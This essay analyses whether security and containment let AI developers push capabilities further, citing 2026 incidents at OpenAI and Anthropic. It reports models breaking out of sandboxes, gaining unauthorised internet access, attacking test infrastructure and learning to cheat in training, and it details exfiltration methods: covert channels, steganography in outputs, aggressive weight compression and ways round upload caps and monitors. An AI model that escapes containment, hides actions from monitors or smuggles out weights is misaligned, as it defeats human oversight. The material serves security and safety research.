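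For self-improvement, High means roughly that the model helps every researcher at OpenAI as much as a good mid-career research engineer would. Critical means fully automated AI research. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at Critical so it could work out further safeguards.

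OpenAI's companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets out how the company meets Californian and European law. It applies to models that OpenAI has released, and only in some cases to models used internally, where the concern is that they might get around oversight. OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is too high. The company says its protections for unreleased weights include encryption, constant monitoring and approval by more than one person.

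An automated researcher could be very useful well before it reached the Critical level in any area. While it stayed at High and was used only inside the company, the framework's main requirements would not yet apply to it, and this mattered in July 2026.

### How OpenAI stopped and restarted, July to October 2026

In July, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test broke out of their sandboxes and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) later claimed that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in. If so, OpenAI was guarding models less closely in its own tests than in its released products, even though models that have yet to pass their safety checks should be guarded more closely.

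OpenAI responded by immediately stopping its leading models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon reopened a narrower and safer way to execute code, then went through the workloads one by one. Some could restart under the new controls, and engineers had to alter others first. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff described this at a security conference in early August as "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

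The framework became relevant on 7 August, when OpenAI concluded from tests that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the July break-in. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, more monitoring, and stronger protection and encryption of the weights. According to Fortune, the framework called for a pause in development, but OpenAI paused only the work that did not meet the requirements it had just written.

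On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, often by running code, and training strengthens whatever scored well. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, as were many Astra workloads, which were waiting for engineers to move them to better-protected environments. OpenAI prioritised safety and alignment research, which Carlsmith's argument would favour.

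OpenAI had also tightened its monitoring, which had previously concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. It now required monitoring for every training run and evaluation with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. OpenAI aimed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the alarm concerned a critical security boundary and staff could not show within another 30 minutes that it was false, they were expected to pause the activity. Even if everyone met these targets, an agent could continue for an hour after detection.

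OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference it watches, with large differences between workloads. For every 100 units of monitored inference, it needs about 20 more for the monitors. With a fixed amount of computing, it could do

$$\frac{100}{120} \approx 83\%$$

as much monitored inference as before. The share of the whole company's computing is smaller, because a lot of that goes on other things, such as updating a model's weights during training. If monitored inference took up half of all computing before the change, the monitors would add a tenth to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) treats the estimate as a fifth of a computing cluster, which is too high. On the other hand, the 20% leaves out the engineering and the lost time. OpenAI describes these as "great cost and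 delays to frontier research" and gives no figure.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later it formally rated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

In September, about three weeks after the restart, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration mistake and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then paused the training of its leading models again. The company contained the incident and set teams of agents to attack the research environments. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the set-up of OpenAI's own services. They used these to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet.

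On 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its leading models, having made repairs. It had barred internet access by then, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI was somewhat reassured because it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from the monitors. Still, these agents had escaped environments that the company had spent the summer strengthening.

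The two halts in reinforcement learning add up to 25 days. In the earlier illustration, with a risk that doubles every four months (about 122 days), 25 days of progress multiply the chance of losing the weights by

$$2^{25/122} \approx 1.15$$

Security work that cut this chance by more than about 13% would therefore have moved the capability limit further than the halts set the company back. That threshold is low, but the calculation leaves out the monitoring and the smaller workloads that stood idle for longer. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the work reduced the chance.

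### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic began moving people to security before the summer's incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that by early April the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Claude Mythos Preview was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff used so many autonomous agents that the old methods of controlling access no longer worked. Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left model training for a time to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped building most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before going back to its old job, and most had done so by early summer.

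Anthropic's effort is the clearest case of a company giving up other work to protect its weights. It reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold the weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Its reasoning also fits the premise that a more capable model attracts more capable thieves. But most of the work it gave up was product development, and it does not report holding back a model because the weights were insufficiently protected.

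Anthropic did pause some model work that summer, for a different reason. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking hacking tests, without their usual safeguards, in an outside company's environment that was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own cyber tests. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

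Restarting the tests and training depended partly on security. Anthropic moved its riskiest internal test sandboxes to stronger isolation and built an automatic monitor that blocks attempts to probe or escape a test environment. It also asked outside testers to commit to a set of precautions. By 31 August the tests and most of the training were running again. Some training environments remained paused, either until staff could check them by hand or until a better version of the monitor was ready.

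The commentary *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* says Anthropic's training pause was similar to OpenAI's two-week halt but smaller. A more exact comparison is difficult because Anthropic has not disclosed how much training it paused or what the pause cost.

Anthropic did not present any of these pauses as a requirement of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for hacking. It seems to have stopped because something had gone wrong. OpenAI's first halt in July was similar, as no model had yet triggered its framework. Both companies stopped some work without waiting for competitors to agree, only months after Anthropic cited competition as its reason for dropping the pledge. But a pause of a few weeks uses up only a small part of a developer's lead. Anthropic's argument was about protections that might take much longer to build, and neither company has yet had to decide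 whether to stop work for that long.

### How much of the pace was due to security

OpenAI's handling of Astra in August is the best evidence that security determines which work can continue. OpenAI allowed training and testing of the model only in environments that met its new security requirements. The capability limit was therefore higher in the better-protected environments, as expected from the argument in premises. According to eWeek, Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see".

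The restart of the large run is harder to interpret, because OpenAI was waiting for more than security. It used smaller runs to study the model's behavior and gather more evidence that the model was aligned. It had also changed the training to discourage cheating and make models more honest.

The change in behaviour was large, at least in OpenAI's own tests. The company took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the July break-in and added tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went for those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. A model that doesn't try to escape needs less containment, so OpenAI might have felt able to restart even with somewhat weaker sandboxes.

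Anthropic's experience also suggests that changes to training can reduce the risk without changing the sandbox. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, and flagged more than a tenth of them for faults such as broken tasks or ways to cheat. It later deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems to score well. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than the publicly available Claude models that Anthropic tested. The company suspects that faulty environments contributed to the July incidents, but doesn't consider them the only cause.

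However, good behaviour in tests is weak grounds for relaxing security. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Even if Astra's perfect record is real, it may not predict how the model will behave in situations nobody thought to test.

The cases also concern containment in general more than weights. In the summer's incidents, agents reached computers they should not have, and neither company reported that a copy of the weights had left its systems. OpenAI's list of 7 August included stronger protection of the weights, but most of the delay OpenAI described came from rebuilding sandboxes, separating networks and extending monitoring. A company with perfectly guarded weights would have had to stop for the same reasons.

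Finally, the companies judged their own compliance. OpenAI wrote the August requirements, decided which workloads met them and declared the large run ready. The September incident came about three weeks later, so OpenAI's confidence in its research environments was at least partly misplaced. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is also rewriting the Preparedness Framework just as its models reach the thresholds. OpenAI has a good reason to update the text, much of which dates from 2023, but doing so lets it change the rules while its models are being judged against them.

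At Anthropic, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy decide whether the safeguards are adequate. Anthropic guarantees an outside review only if a model has passed the automated research threshold and the published risk report leaves out information a safety researcher would consider important. The company's trustees can also ask for an outside review.

Outside checks have begun and have already found problems. On 22 October METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

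## The case that security moves the limit little, or costs too much

Some critics of the security argument think each improvement lasts only until the next model, because a model that is better at research is also better at escaping. Agents did escape from OpenAI's strengthened environments in September 2026, as these critics would have expected. Other critics accept that strong security works, but think it slows research so much that a careful developer would lose its lead to a careless one.

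### Why containment may fail as models improve

AI research and hacking need many of the same skills. To debug a training run, a model reads unfamiliar code, works out why it fails and tries changes until something works. An attacker breaking into a server does much the same. A developer would find it hard to train a model for one without improving it at the other, so a model worth using as a researcher is probably also a stronger attacker than any model the company's defences have faced.

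The defender also has to close every route out, while the model needs only one. Suppose there are 40 separate routes, and each has a 1% chance of being open because somebody made a mistake. The chance that at least one is open is

$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 0.33$$

However, this sum counts only routes that lead all the way out, and a well-designed system has few of them, because a model that escapes its sandbox may still face a hardened inference server and a monitored network.

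Finally, a single failure may be permanent, since a developer may never find or delete an escaped copy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly argues that developers cannot wait for severe risks to happen before deciding how to prevent them. In most software security, companies repair flaws after somebody has exploited them. That is still possible when a failure doesn't lose the weights, and OpenAI and Anthropic could still make repairs after the summer's incidents. A developer may therefore get several chances to fix its outer defences, but it may not get a second chance if the last barrier fails.

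If these critics are right, the risk of escape takes less and less time to double as models improve. If it doubled every month, a tenfold improvement in security would give a developer little more than three months of further progress.

### What the older literature expected from a box

Computer scientists worked on confinement long before anyone applied it to AI. They wanted to let a customer run someone else's program on private data without the program leaking any of it. One early rule was that if a confined program calls a program the customer doesn't trust, the second program must be confined too. An automated AI researcher continually writes and calls new programs, so its confinement has to cover all of them.

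The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defined the corresponding problem for AI. In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), he proposed a protocol for a more secure environment, and claimed only that it "might delay" the harm from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he called secure long-term confinement unlikely and hoped to give researchers a little more time. One of his reasons is covert channels, which are ways of sending information through something not designed for it. For example, an AI that controls its processor's cooling fan could use it to signal in Morse code.

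*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) considers a narrower design, an "oracle" AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. A closely related paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, warns that people might still fall for an oracle's manipulation or come to depend on it, but calls oracles "strictly safer than general AIs".

An oracle becomes safer as its answers get shorter. Slides from MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe the strictest policy as asking only a few multiple-choice questions, which leaves no room for hidden messages. The answers to twenty questions with four options each carry 40 bits, the same as five characters of text. Developers want an automated researcher to write long programs, which they then run, so one that could return only five characters would be useless.

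Testing such a system may not be safe either. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) warned that an AI with human-level intelligence might tamper with its test environment, copy itself to the internet or persuade its operators to do something dangerous. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 incidents also happened during tests.

Yampolskiy (2020) had become more pessimistic. He wrote in *On Controllability of AI* that experts generally regard restricting an AI's abilities or surroundings as a temporary measure at best. He also argued that humanity will get only one chance at the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and that partial safety has no value where extinction is possible.

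Yampolskiy deliberately chose the hardest case, and he allows that people may have several attempts at easier ones. A developer deciding whether to run next year's model has an easier case, because its defences only need to hold against that model. A box that eventually fails is also compatible with the claim that security raises the capability limit, since the claim is only that security allows some months of additional progress. The older literature gives good reasons to expect every box to fail eventually, but no indication of the capability at which that would happen.

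### The argument from computability

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, tried to prove that total containment is impossible. They started from the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run forever, and in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can correctly tell which will happen for every program and every input. The new proof shows that a perfect test for harm would also solve the halting problem:

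1. Suppose somebody has a perfect harm test. Given any program and its input, the test always finishes and correctly answers whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T, with its input, and write a longer program that first runs T and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. T itself harms nobody, because it runs in isolation from the outside world. The longer program therefore does harm if T finishes, and otherwise does none.
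4. Apply the harm test to the longer program. Its answer reveals whether T finishes.
5. This would work for every T, which contradicts Turing's result. A perfect harm test therefore cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping an AI whenever there is reason to predict harm and letting it run otherwise. To do that without error, a developer would need a perfect test for harm. They also assume that a superintelligence can run any program that a general-purpose computer can, with input as complicated as the state of the world.

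The proof is valid, but few security engineers would accept the definition. A developer can accept blocking some harmless programs. If it stops every program after an hour, it never needs to know which ones would run forever, though it will also stop some that would have finished a minute later. Similarly, a machine with no network connection cannot upload the weights over a network, whatever program it runs, so nobody has to predict what the program will do. The proof relies on this kind of restriction in its third step, where T is harmless because it is isolated. Alfonseca and colleagues consider complete isolation, but object that it would mean giving up the benefits of the AI.

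The theorem also applies to an ordinary laptop, which can run arbitrary programs, so it gives no reason to think that containment gets harder as models improve, which is the claim that matters for a capability limit. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use smartphones every day without proof that the software is safe, but doubt that such practical confidence would extend to a superintelligence.

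The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied to the paper within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Likewise, engineers can often establish what a particular program will do, especially if they wrote it with that in mind. A developer could also design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

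That last suggestion is much less useful for an automated AI researcher, which has to write and run new programs. Its developer would do better to restrict what those programs can access.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose building a system from parts with proven properties and forcing it to stop after a fixed number of steps. A second program, which they call a judge, then checks each output and replaces any that it rejects with a harmless default. The final output always satisfies the judge, so nobody has to test every possible input. Such testing would be hopeless anyway. A prompt of only 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, has

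$$2^{8000} \approx 10^{2408}$$

possible versions.

Melo and colleagues warn that an agent also needs a step limit covering its whole loop, because the scaffold may keep calling the language model without end even if the model stops after each response. They also say the main practical difficulty is writing the judge. For an automated researcher, the judge would have to recognise subtle sabotage in thousands of lines of code, which is close to the original problem. A judge that only checked whether a file was leaving the network would be much easier to write.

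Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a guarantee for one system does not carry over once the system modifies itself. Automated researchers may rewrite the software they run on, and after every change the developer must either wait for a new check or run an unchecked version. Gumbau Mezquita also shows that for any check covering finitely many cases, a system can be built that behaves well in all of them and badly elsewhere. He doesn't claim that such a system is likely to arise by accident, so his result rules out certainty but doesn't show how often real checks would fail.

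He concludes that every method of containment gives up some generality, speed or accuracy. A box, for instance, limits what the AI can do in the world. This is a weaker claim than "containment is impossible", and a security engineer could agree with it.

Alfonseca and colleagues make a similar concession. They accept that approximate tests for harm might have an arbitrarily small error rate, as long as it isn't zero. For automated researchers the number of tasks then matters a great deal. If a million tasks a year each have a one-in-a-million chance of ending in an undetected escape, the yearly chance of at least one escape is

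$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10^6} \approx 63\%$$

At an error rate of one in a billion per task, the yearly risk is 0.1%. A developer that runs more agents each year must lower that rate to keep the yearly risk constant. Turchin (2021) accepts that a box is a poor defence by itself and recommends it as one of several layers, as in a nuclear power plant.

### The argument from racing

Even if containment works well enough, it might be too burdensome to use. MIRI's slides grade containment by how much disruption developers will accept: some will use it only if it doesn't get in the way, others will accept large but reasonable burdens during tests, and a few will want a provable guarantee. SL5, with its code reviews and closed networks, would be far too disruptive for the first group. *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that security able to withstand states would slow research "a lot", including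 safety research.

The security slows the developer that adopts it but not its rivals. If that developer falls behind, a less careful company will build the most capable models, and the world may be no safer. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it dropped its pledge to pause. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* adds that the expense and delay of SL5 give companies an incentive not to build it. Even a company that pays for the security might still be vulnerable. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's finding that stopping determined states may be impossible without government help.

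Protecting one model also achieves less if a thief can steal a similar model from a less secure company or wait for somebody to publish one. The wait depends on how far open models lag behind the best ones.

Some people go further and argue that guarding the weights makes a race worse. If two countries cannot inspect each other's models, each may hurry for fear that the other is ahead. On this view, it might be better if each had access to the other's models, much as two nuclear powers may be calmer if each knows how many warheads the other has. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a country that steals an automated researcher can use it, while learning how many warheads a rival has does not add to a country's own stock.

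The usual reply to the racing argument is that a developer cannot keep a lead that others can steal. *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), argues that America needs a healthy lead over China to have time to make AI safe, and that it will lose this lead unless companies improve their security. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, lists tighter controls on chips and guidelines for protecting weights among its proposals for extending the American lead.

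An example with invented numbers shows what the two sides disagree about. A leading developer has an automated researcher and could use it to train a far more capable successor in 8 months. A rival with fewer chips would need at least 10 months to do the same with an equally good researcher. The rival could build that researcher in 12 months or steal the leader's immediately. The leader can spend any spare months on safety work or on negotiating with the rival.

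| | Leader needs | Rival needs at least | Spare months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra security, no theft | 8 | 22 | 14 |
| No extra security, immediate theft | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Perfect security, research 20% slower | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| Perfect security, research at half speed | 16 | 22 | 6 |

At a 20% slowdown, security costs 2 months for certain and saves 12 if the rival would otherwise have stolen the weights. It increases the expected number of spare months if the chance of theft without it is above

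$$\frac{\text{months that security costs}}{\text{months that the rival is behind}} = \frac{2}{12} \approx 17\%$$

If security halves the speed of research, it is worth adopting only when the chance of theft is above 67%. A close rival also weakens the case for security. If the rival is only 3 months behind, even a 20% slowdown is worth accepting only when theft is more than 67% likely, and if research ran at half speed, the leader would lose its advantage.

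The racing argument is therefore stronger the more security slows a developer and the closer its rivals are. But the example covers only theft, and a close race is no reason to neglect defences against escape. The example also assumes that the developer's lead consists entirely of its weights. Aschenbrenner worries more about stolen algorithmic insights, which he expects to matter more within a few years than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. If he is right, a developer that protects only its weights would be slowed by the security and could still lose much of its lead.

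### Where the views part

Supporters and critics of the security argument disagree mainly about four things:

1. Can a developer put a firm bound on outgoing data? A cap on uploads doesn't require anyone to predict what a model will do, so it may hold even against a very skilled one. If models can get around it, the critics' doubts about containment extend to the weights themselves.
2. Do sandboxes hold against models that are able to do research? Such models need room to write and run code, and a sandbox that allows this is harder to seal than an oracle that answers multiple-choice questions.
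3. How much harm can a model do without escaping? *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that sabotage alone is enough for a catastrophe. If so, sabotage may set the capability limit, and better protection of the weights would not raise it.
4. Can security arrive in time, at a cost that developers can bear? Even excellent defences don't help if they are ready only after the models that need them, or if they slow a careful developer so much that a careless one overtakes it.

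## Can limits on outgoing data keep the weights inside?

A cap on how much data can leave a group of machines is harder for a skilled model to get around than a sandbox, because skill does not let it send a file over a low-bandwidth connection any faster.

In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024), Ryan Greenblatt described how a developer could limit the total data its inference servers send out. Model weights are so much larger than most secrets that even an attacker who controlled all of those servers would need a long time to get the weights out over the network. Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that the limit would fairly cheaply stop anyone who doesn't physically enter the data centre, and about a 60% chance that it would be a useful line of defence even without a strong guarantee. He says he is not a security expert, and how well the limit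 would work depends heavily on traffic figures that only the companies have.

### How long a removal would take

The time depends on three quantities:

$$\text{days needed} = \frac{\text{compressed size of the weights}}{\text{outgoing data per day} \times \text{share the attacker can use}}$$

The outgoing data per day is whatever the cap allows, and the cap can't be lower than the traffic that legitimate work needs.

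The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A developer runs 30,000 research agents, and each writes 50 tokens a second:

$$30{,}000 \times 50 \times 86{,}400 \approx 130\ \text{billion tokens a day}$$

At about four bytes per token, the text comes to 518 GB a day. If all of it leaves the protected machines, the cap must allow 518 GB a day, and an attacker could steal 1 TB of weights in about two days. If only 1% of the text leaves, the cap can be 5.2 GB a day, and the same theft would take about 193 days. An attacker who first compresses the weights to a tenth of their size would need about 19 days.

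| Outgoing data per day | Weights of 1 TB | Same weights, compressed 10-fold | Same weights, compressed 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 518 GB (all the text) | 1.9 days | 4.6 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 52 GB (10% of it) | 19 days | 1.9 days | 1.2 days |
| 5.2 GB (1% of it) | 193 days | 19 days | 12 days |
| 0.52 GB (1% of it, compressed 10-fold) | 1,929 days | 193 days | 121 days |

These times assume that the attacker uses the whole allowance and no legitimate answers get out, which somebody would probably notice. Greenblatt expected attackers to hide pieces of the weights in genuine answers instead. They could then use only a small part of the traffic, because users notice strange or poor text.

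But a small part of a very large flow of outgoing data may be enough to steal a model. A commenter on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* imagined an attacker stealing a 0.64 TB model by hiding 128 bytes in each user session. The theft would take more than 40 years at 10 million sessions a month, but about five months at a billion. Odd phrasing may also go unnoticed for longer in automated research than in a chatbot's replies, because programs rather than people read most of what an agent writes.

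A long removal time is useful mainly because it gives the developer time to find the thief before the theft is complete. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) distinguish thefts by speed in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. Some finish before any human can react. Others take days or weeks, which gives a security team the chance to step in, and a theft that takes years may yield a model nobody wants any more. This last point is less reassuring for self-exfiltration than for theft by a rival company that wants a leading model, because a model that was dangerous when it began to leak will still be dangerous a year later.

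Greenblatt suggests making slow theft harder by regularly shuffling the neurons within a model's layers. Shuffling doesn't affect the output as long as the neurons' connections move with them, but pieces of the weights copied before and after a shuffle would not fit together. The thief would have to undo each shuffle on the developer's machines without anyone noticing, or send out much more data.

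### Why internal research may be easier to cap

A cap on outgoing data has to leave room for the answers a public service sends its customers, and popular services send a great deal. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is about 1 TB, so with only a cap in place, the weights could leave in about one day. The estimate starts from a trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, but mistakenly counts them as 500 GB at two bytes each, when they come to 2 TB. Correcting this raises the figure for OpenAI to 4 TB a day and shortens the time to six hours. Someone commenting on the post used Google's published totals instead and estimated 1 to 10 TB of output per data centre per day, for models of 1 to 10 TB. On those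 figures, the weights could take between a few hours and ten days to leave.

Greenblatt had been more hopeful because he guessed that a model's lifetime output would be at most ten or a hundred times its training text. He reasoned that a developer who expected its best model to write vastly more text than it was trained on would do better to spend more on training. A common rule for efficient training uses about 20 tokens per parameter, so he concluded that the output in tokens and the number of parameters might be roughly similar. His own upper range doesn't support this, since ten times the training text would be 200 tokens per parameter, and a public service would then send out the equivalent of the weights many times over. He also assumed weights of about 100 TB for GPT-6, well above the 2026 estimates for leading models, though he warned that more efficient methods could make the real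 figure much smaller.

Research inside the company is different because most of its output doesn't need to leave. Greenblatt proposed an inner data centre that holds the weights, an intermediate one beside it where approved researchers work, and a strict cap on the data that leaves them for the outside world. Automated researchers suit this arrangement because they don't need to work from home or take a laptop to a conference. Their reasoning can stay inside, and so can the nine rejected answers when the developer has a model write ten and keeps the best. A figure of 1% is therefore plausible, though no company has published a real one.

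Where the developer draws the boundary matters as much as the size of the cap. If the boundary surrounds only the inference servers, every command an agent sends to its sandbox has to cross it. If the sandboxes are also inside, very little has to cross, but the model's unreviewed code runs on the same side as the weights. The SL5 draft puts sandboxes outside the weight enclaves but still on a closed network, so a thief who got the weights out of an enclave would have to get past a second barrier.

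The draft's control on outgoing data, *Prevent Exfiltration*, lists ways to reduce what crosses the enclave boundary. The developer can remove the model's reasoning from each response, or combine many results into a summary. It can also have the strong model write only a high-level plan for an experiment and leave the programming to less capable models on the wider network. This last option could greatly reduce outgoing data, but the developer would lose the strong model's help with the code, which is much of the reason it wanted an automated researcher.

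### Compression on both sides

A developer can lower the cap without losing any work if it compresses the text before sending it. Greenblatt's method uses a weaker model whose theft the developer could accept, with one copy inside the boundary and another outside. Both copies predict each token, and the inside machine sends only enough information to correct the prediction. A token to which the weaker model gave a very high probability takes almost no data to send. Fabien Roger tested this for Greenblatt with small open models, training the weaker one to imitate the stronger, and got below one bit per token, while Greenblatt hoped for as little as 0.1 bits.

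At one bit per token, the 130 billion tokens a day in the earlier example come to about 16 GB instead of 518 GB. Even if all the tokens left, sending out 1 TB of uncompressed weights at that rate would take 62 days.

The 2026 work by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, who include the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, tested this approach on real conversations and then tried methods that don't preserve the exact text. Their time estimates start from a model that could leave in one day:

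| Method | Text | Size after compression | Estimated time to remove the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model predicts each token | Chatbot conversations | 18% | 5 days |
| Weak model with extra training on the topic | Chatbot conversations | 9% | 10 days |
| Strong model shortens its own answer first | Maths and coding problems | 3% | 20 days |
| Strong model answers ten yes/no questions | Maths, science and coding problems | 0.06% to 0.4% | 250 days, if it always worked |

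(A size of 3% would by itself give 33 days, so the figure of 20 is cautious.)

In the last method, a small model drafts a solution and writes ten yes/no questions about it. The strong model knows the prompt and has a copy of the small model, so it can work out the questions itself and send only the ten answers across the boundary, at one bit each. A typical full answer by Claude Opus to a competition maths problem is about 18,000 bits. The small model then uses the answers to revise its draft. With Claude Haiku asking and Opus answering, the method closed 23 to 72% of the gap between them on easier tests and 7 to 38% on harder ones. On several of the easier tests, Haiku did nearly as well when it answered its own questions.

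An automated researcher could use the first two methods straight away, since they deliver code exactly as the model wrote it. A shortened answer may be good enough for a progress report but not for a program. The yes/no method does worst on hard problems, where a developer most needs its best model. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* acknowledges that it isn't ready for production.

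Companies routinely compress models to make them cheaper to run. Thieves can compress them too, and because they only need the file to be small, they can accept a slow recovery afterwards. *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* (Brown and Mazeika) reports that compression designed for theft can shrink a model up to 16-fold with little loss, and cut the time a theft takes from months to days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) extends this work. The Center for AI Safety, one of the organisations behind that research, explains in its newsletter *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* that the thief repairs the model with a small amount of further training while decompressing it. The newsletter concludes that theft may be feasible even where a developer limits bandwidth.

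In the earlier example, 16-fold compression reduces the time needed to steal the weights from 193 days to 12. To restore the full 193 days, the developer has to cut the cap from 5.2 GB a day to about 0.3 GB. Compression weakens upload limits considerably but does not defeat them, because the developer can usually compress outgoing text at least as well as a thief can compress weights. Greenblatt also considered a thief who uses the developer's own chips to train a small imitation of the model and then steals the imitation. He thought this would be very hard to hide because it would occupy many chips for a long time.

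### Checking the text that leaves

A developer can slow a thief further by checking that the outgoing text is what the model would have written. Rinberg and colleagues studied an attacker who controls an inference server and uses steganography to hide the weights in normal-looking answers, for example by choosing between synonyms according to a code. Simple filters catch long strings of digits or very improbable text, but a careful attacker can avoid producing either.

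The check relies on how a model generates text. For each position, the model calculates a probability for every possible token, and a random number then selects one. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that the server can record. Another machine with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore select the same token nearly every time. Exceptions arise because computers round numbers, so chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is selected. In the experiments, rounding left more than one possible token at only about 2% of positions.

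The system works in three steps:

1. A server between the model and the users logs every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server takes a random sample from the log and passes each finished text through a trusted copy of the model. One pass gives the probabilities at every position, so checking a token takes a third to a fifth of the computing needed to write it, at least for short texts.
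3. The verification server flags any token that rounding is unlikely to explain.

An attacker who wants to avoid flags can only choose among the tokens that the check would accept. If the check would accept $n$ tokens at some position, the choice can carry at most $\log_2 n$ bits. Where only one token is acceptable, the attacker can hide nothing, because $\log_2 1 = 0$. Adding up these limits over a whole text gives an upper limit on how much any hidden code could carry.

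Rinberg and colleagues measured the ceiling for four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B, the ceiling was below 0.5% of what an attacker could send without the check, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long. Stealing a 1 TB model through 1 TB of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one.

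Rinberg and colleagues give two false-alarm rates for this result, below 1% in their summary and 0.01% in their list of contributions. If the developer in the example checked all 130 billion tokens a day, the check would wrongly flag up to 1.3 billion of them at the higher rate and 13 million at the lower. That is too many to investigate individually, so the developer would have to look for users or machines with unusually many flags. Rinberg and colleagues leave open how best to combine the flags, since that depends on how the attacker spreads the theft.

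The developer doesn't have to check everything, though. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of containing at least one:

$$1 - 0.99^{460} \approx 0.99$$

One such message may not prove anything. Finding a hundred with the same confidence requires a sample of 12,460 messages, which is still a tiny fraction of a day's traffic.

Combined with a strict cap, the 200-fold slowdown stretches 193 days to more than a century. The result then depends much less on the arithmetic than on the assumptions behind it. The verification server must be honest, the log must be complete, and the attacker must not control the sample or seeds. The attacker must also have no side channel, such as a code based on the timing of messages. These conditions are harder to guarantee if automated researchers write the logging software. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping the verification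 code simple, so that people can monitor every change to it, and running it on isolated machines.

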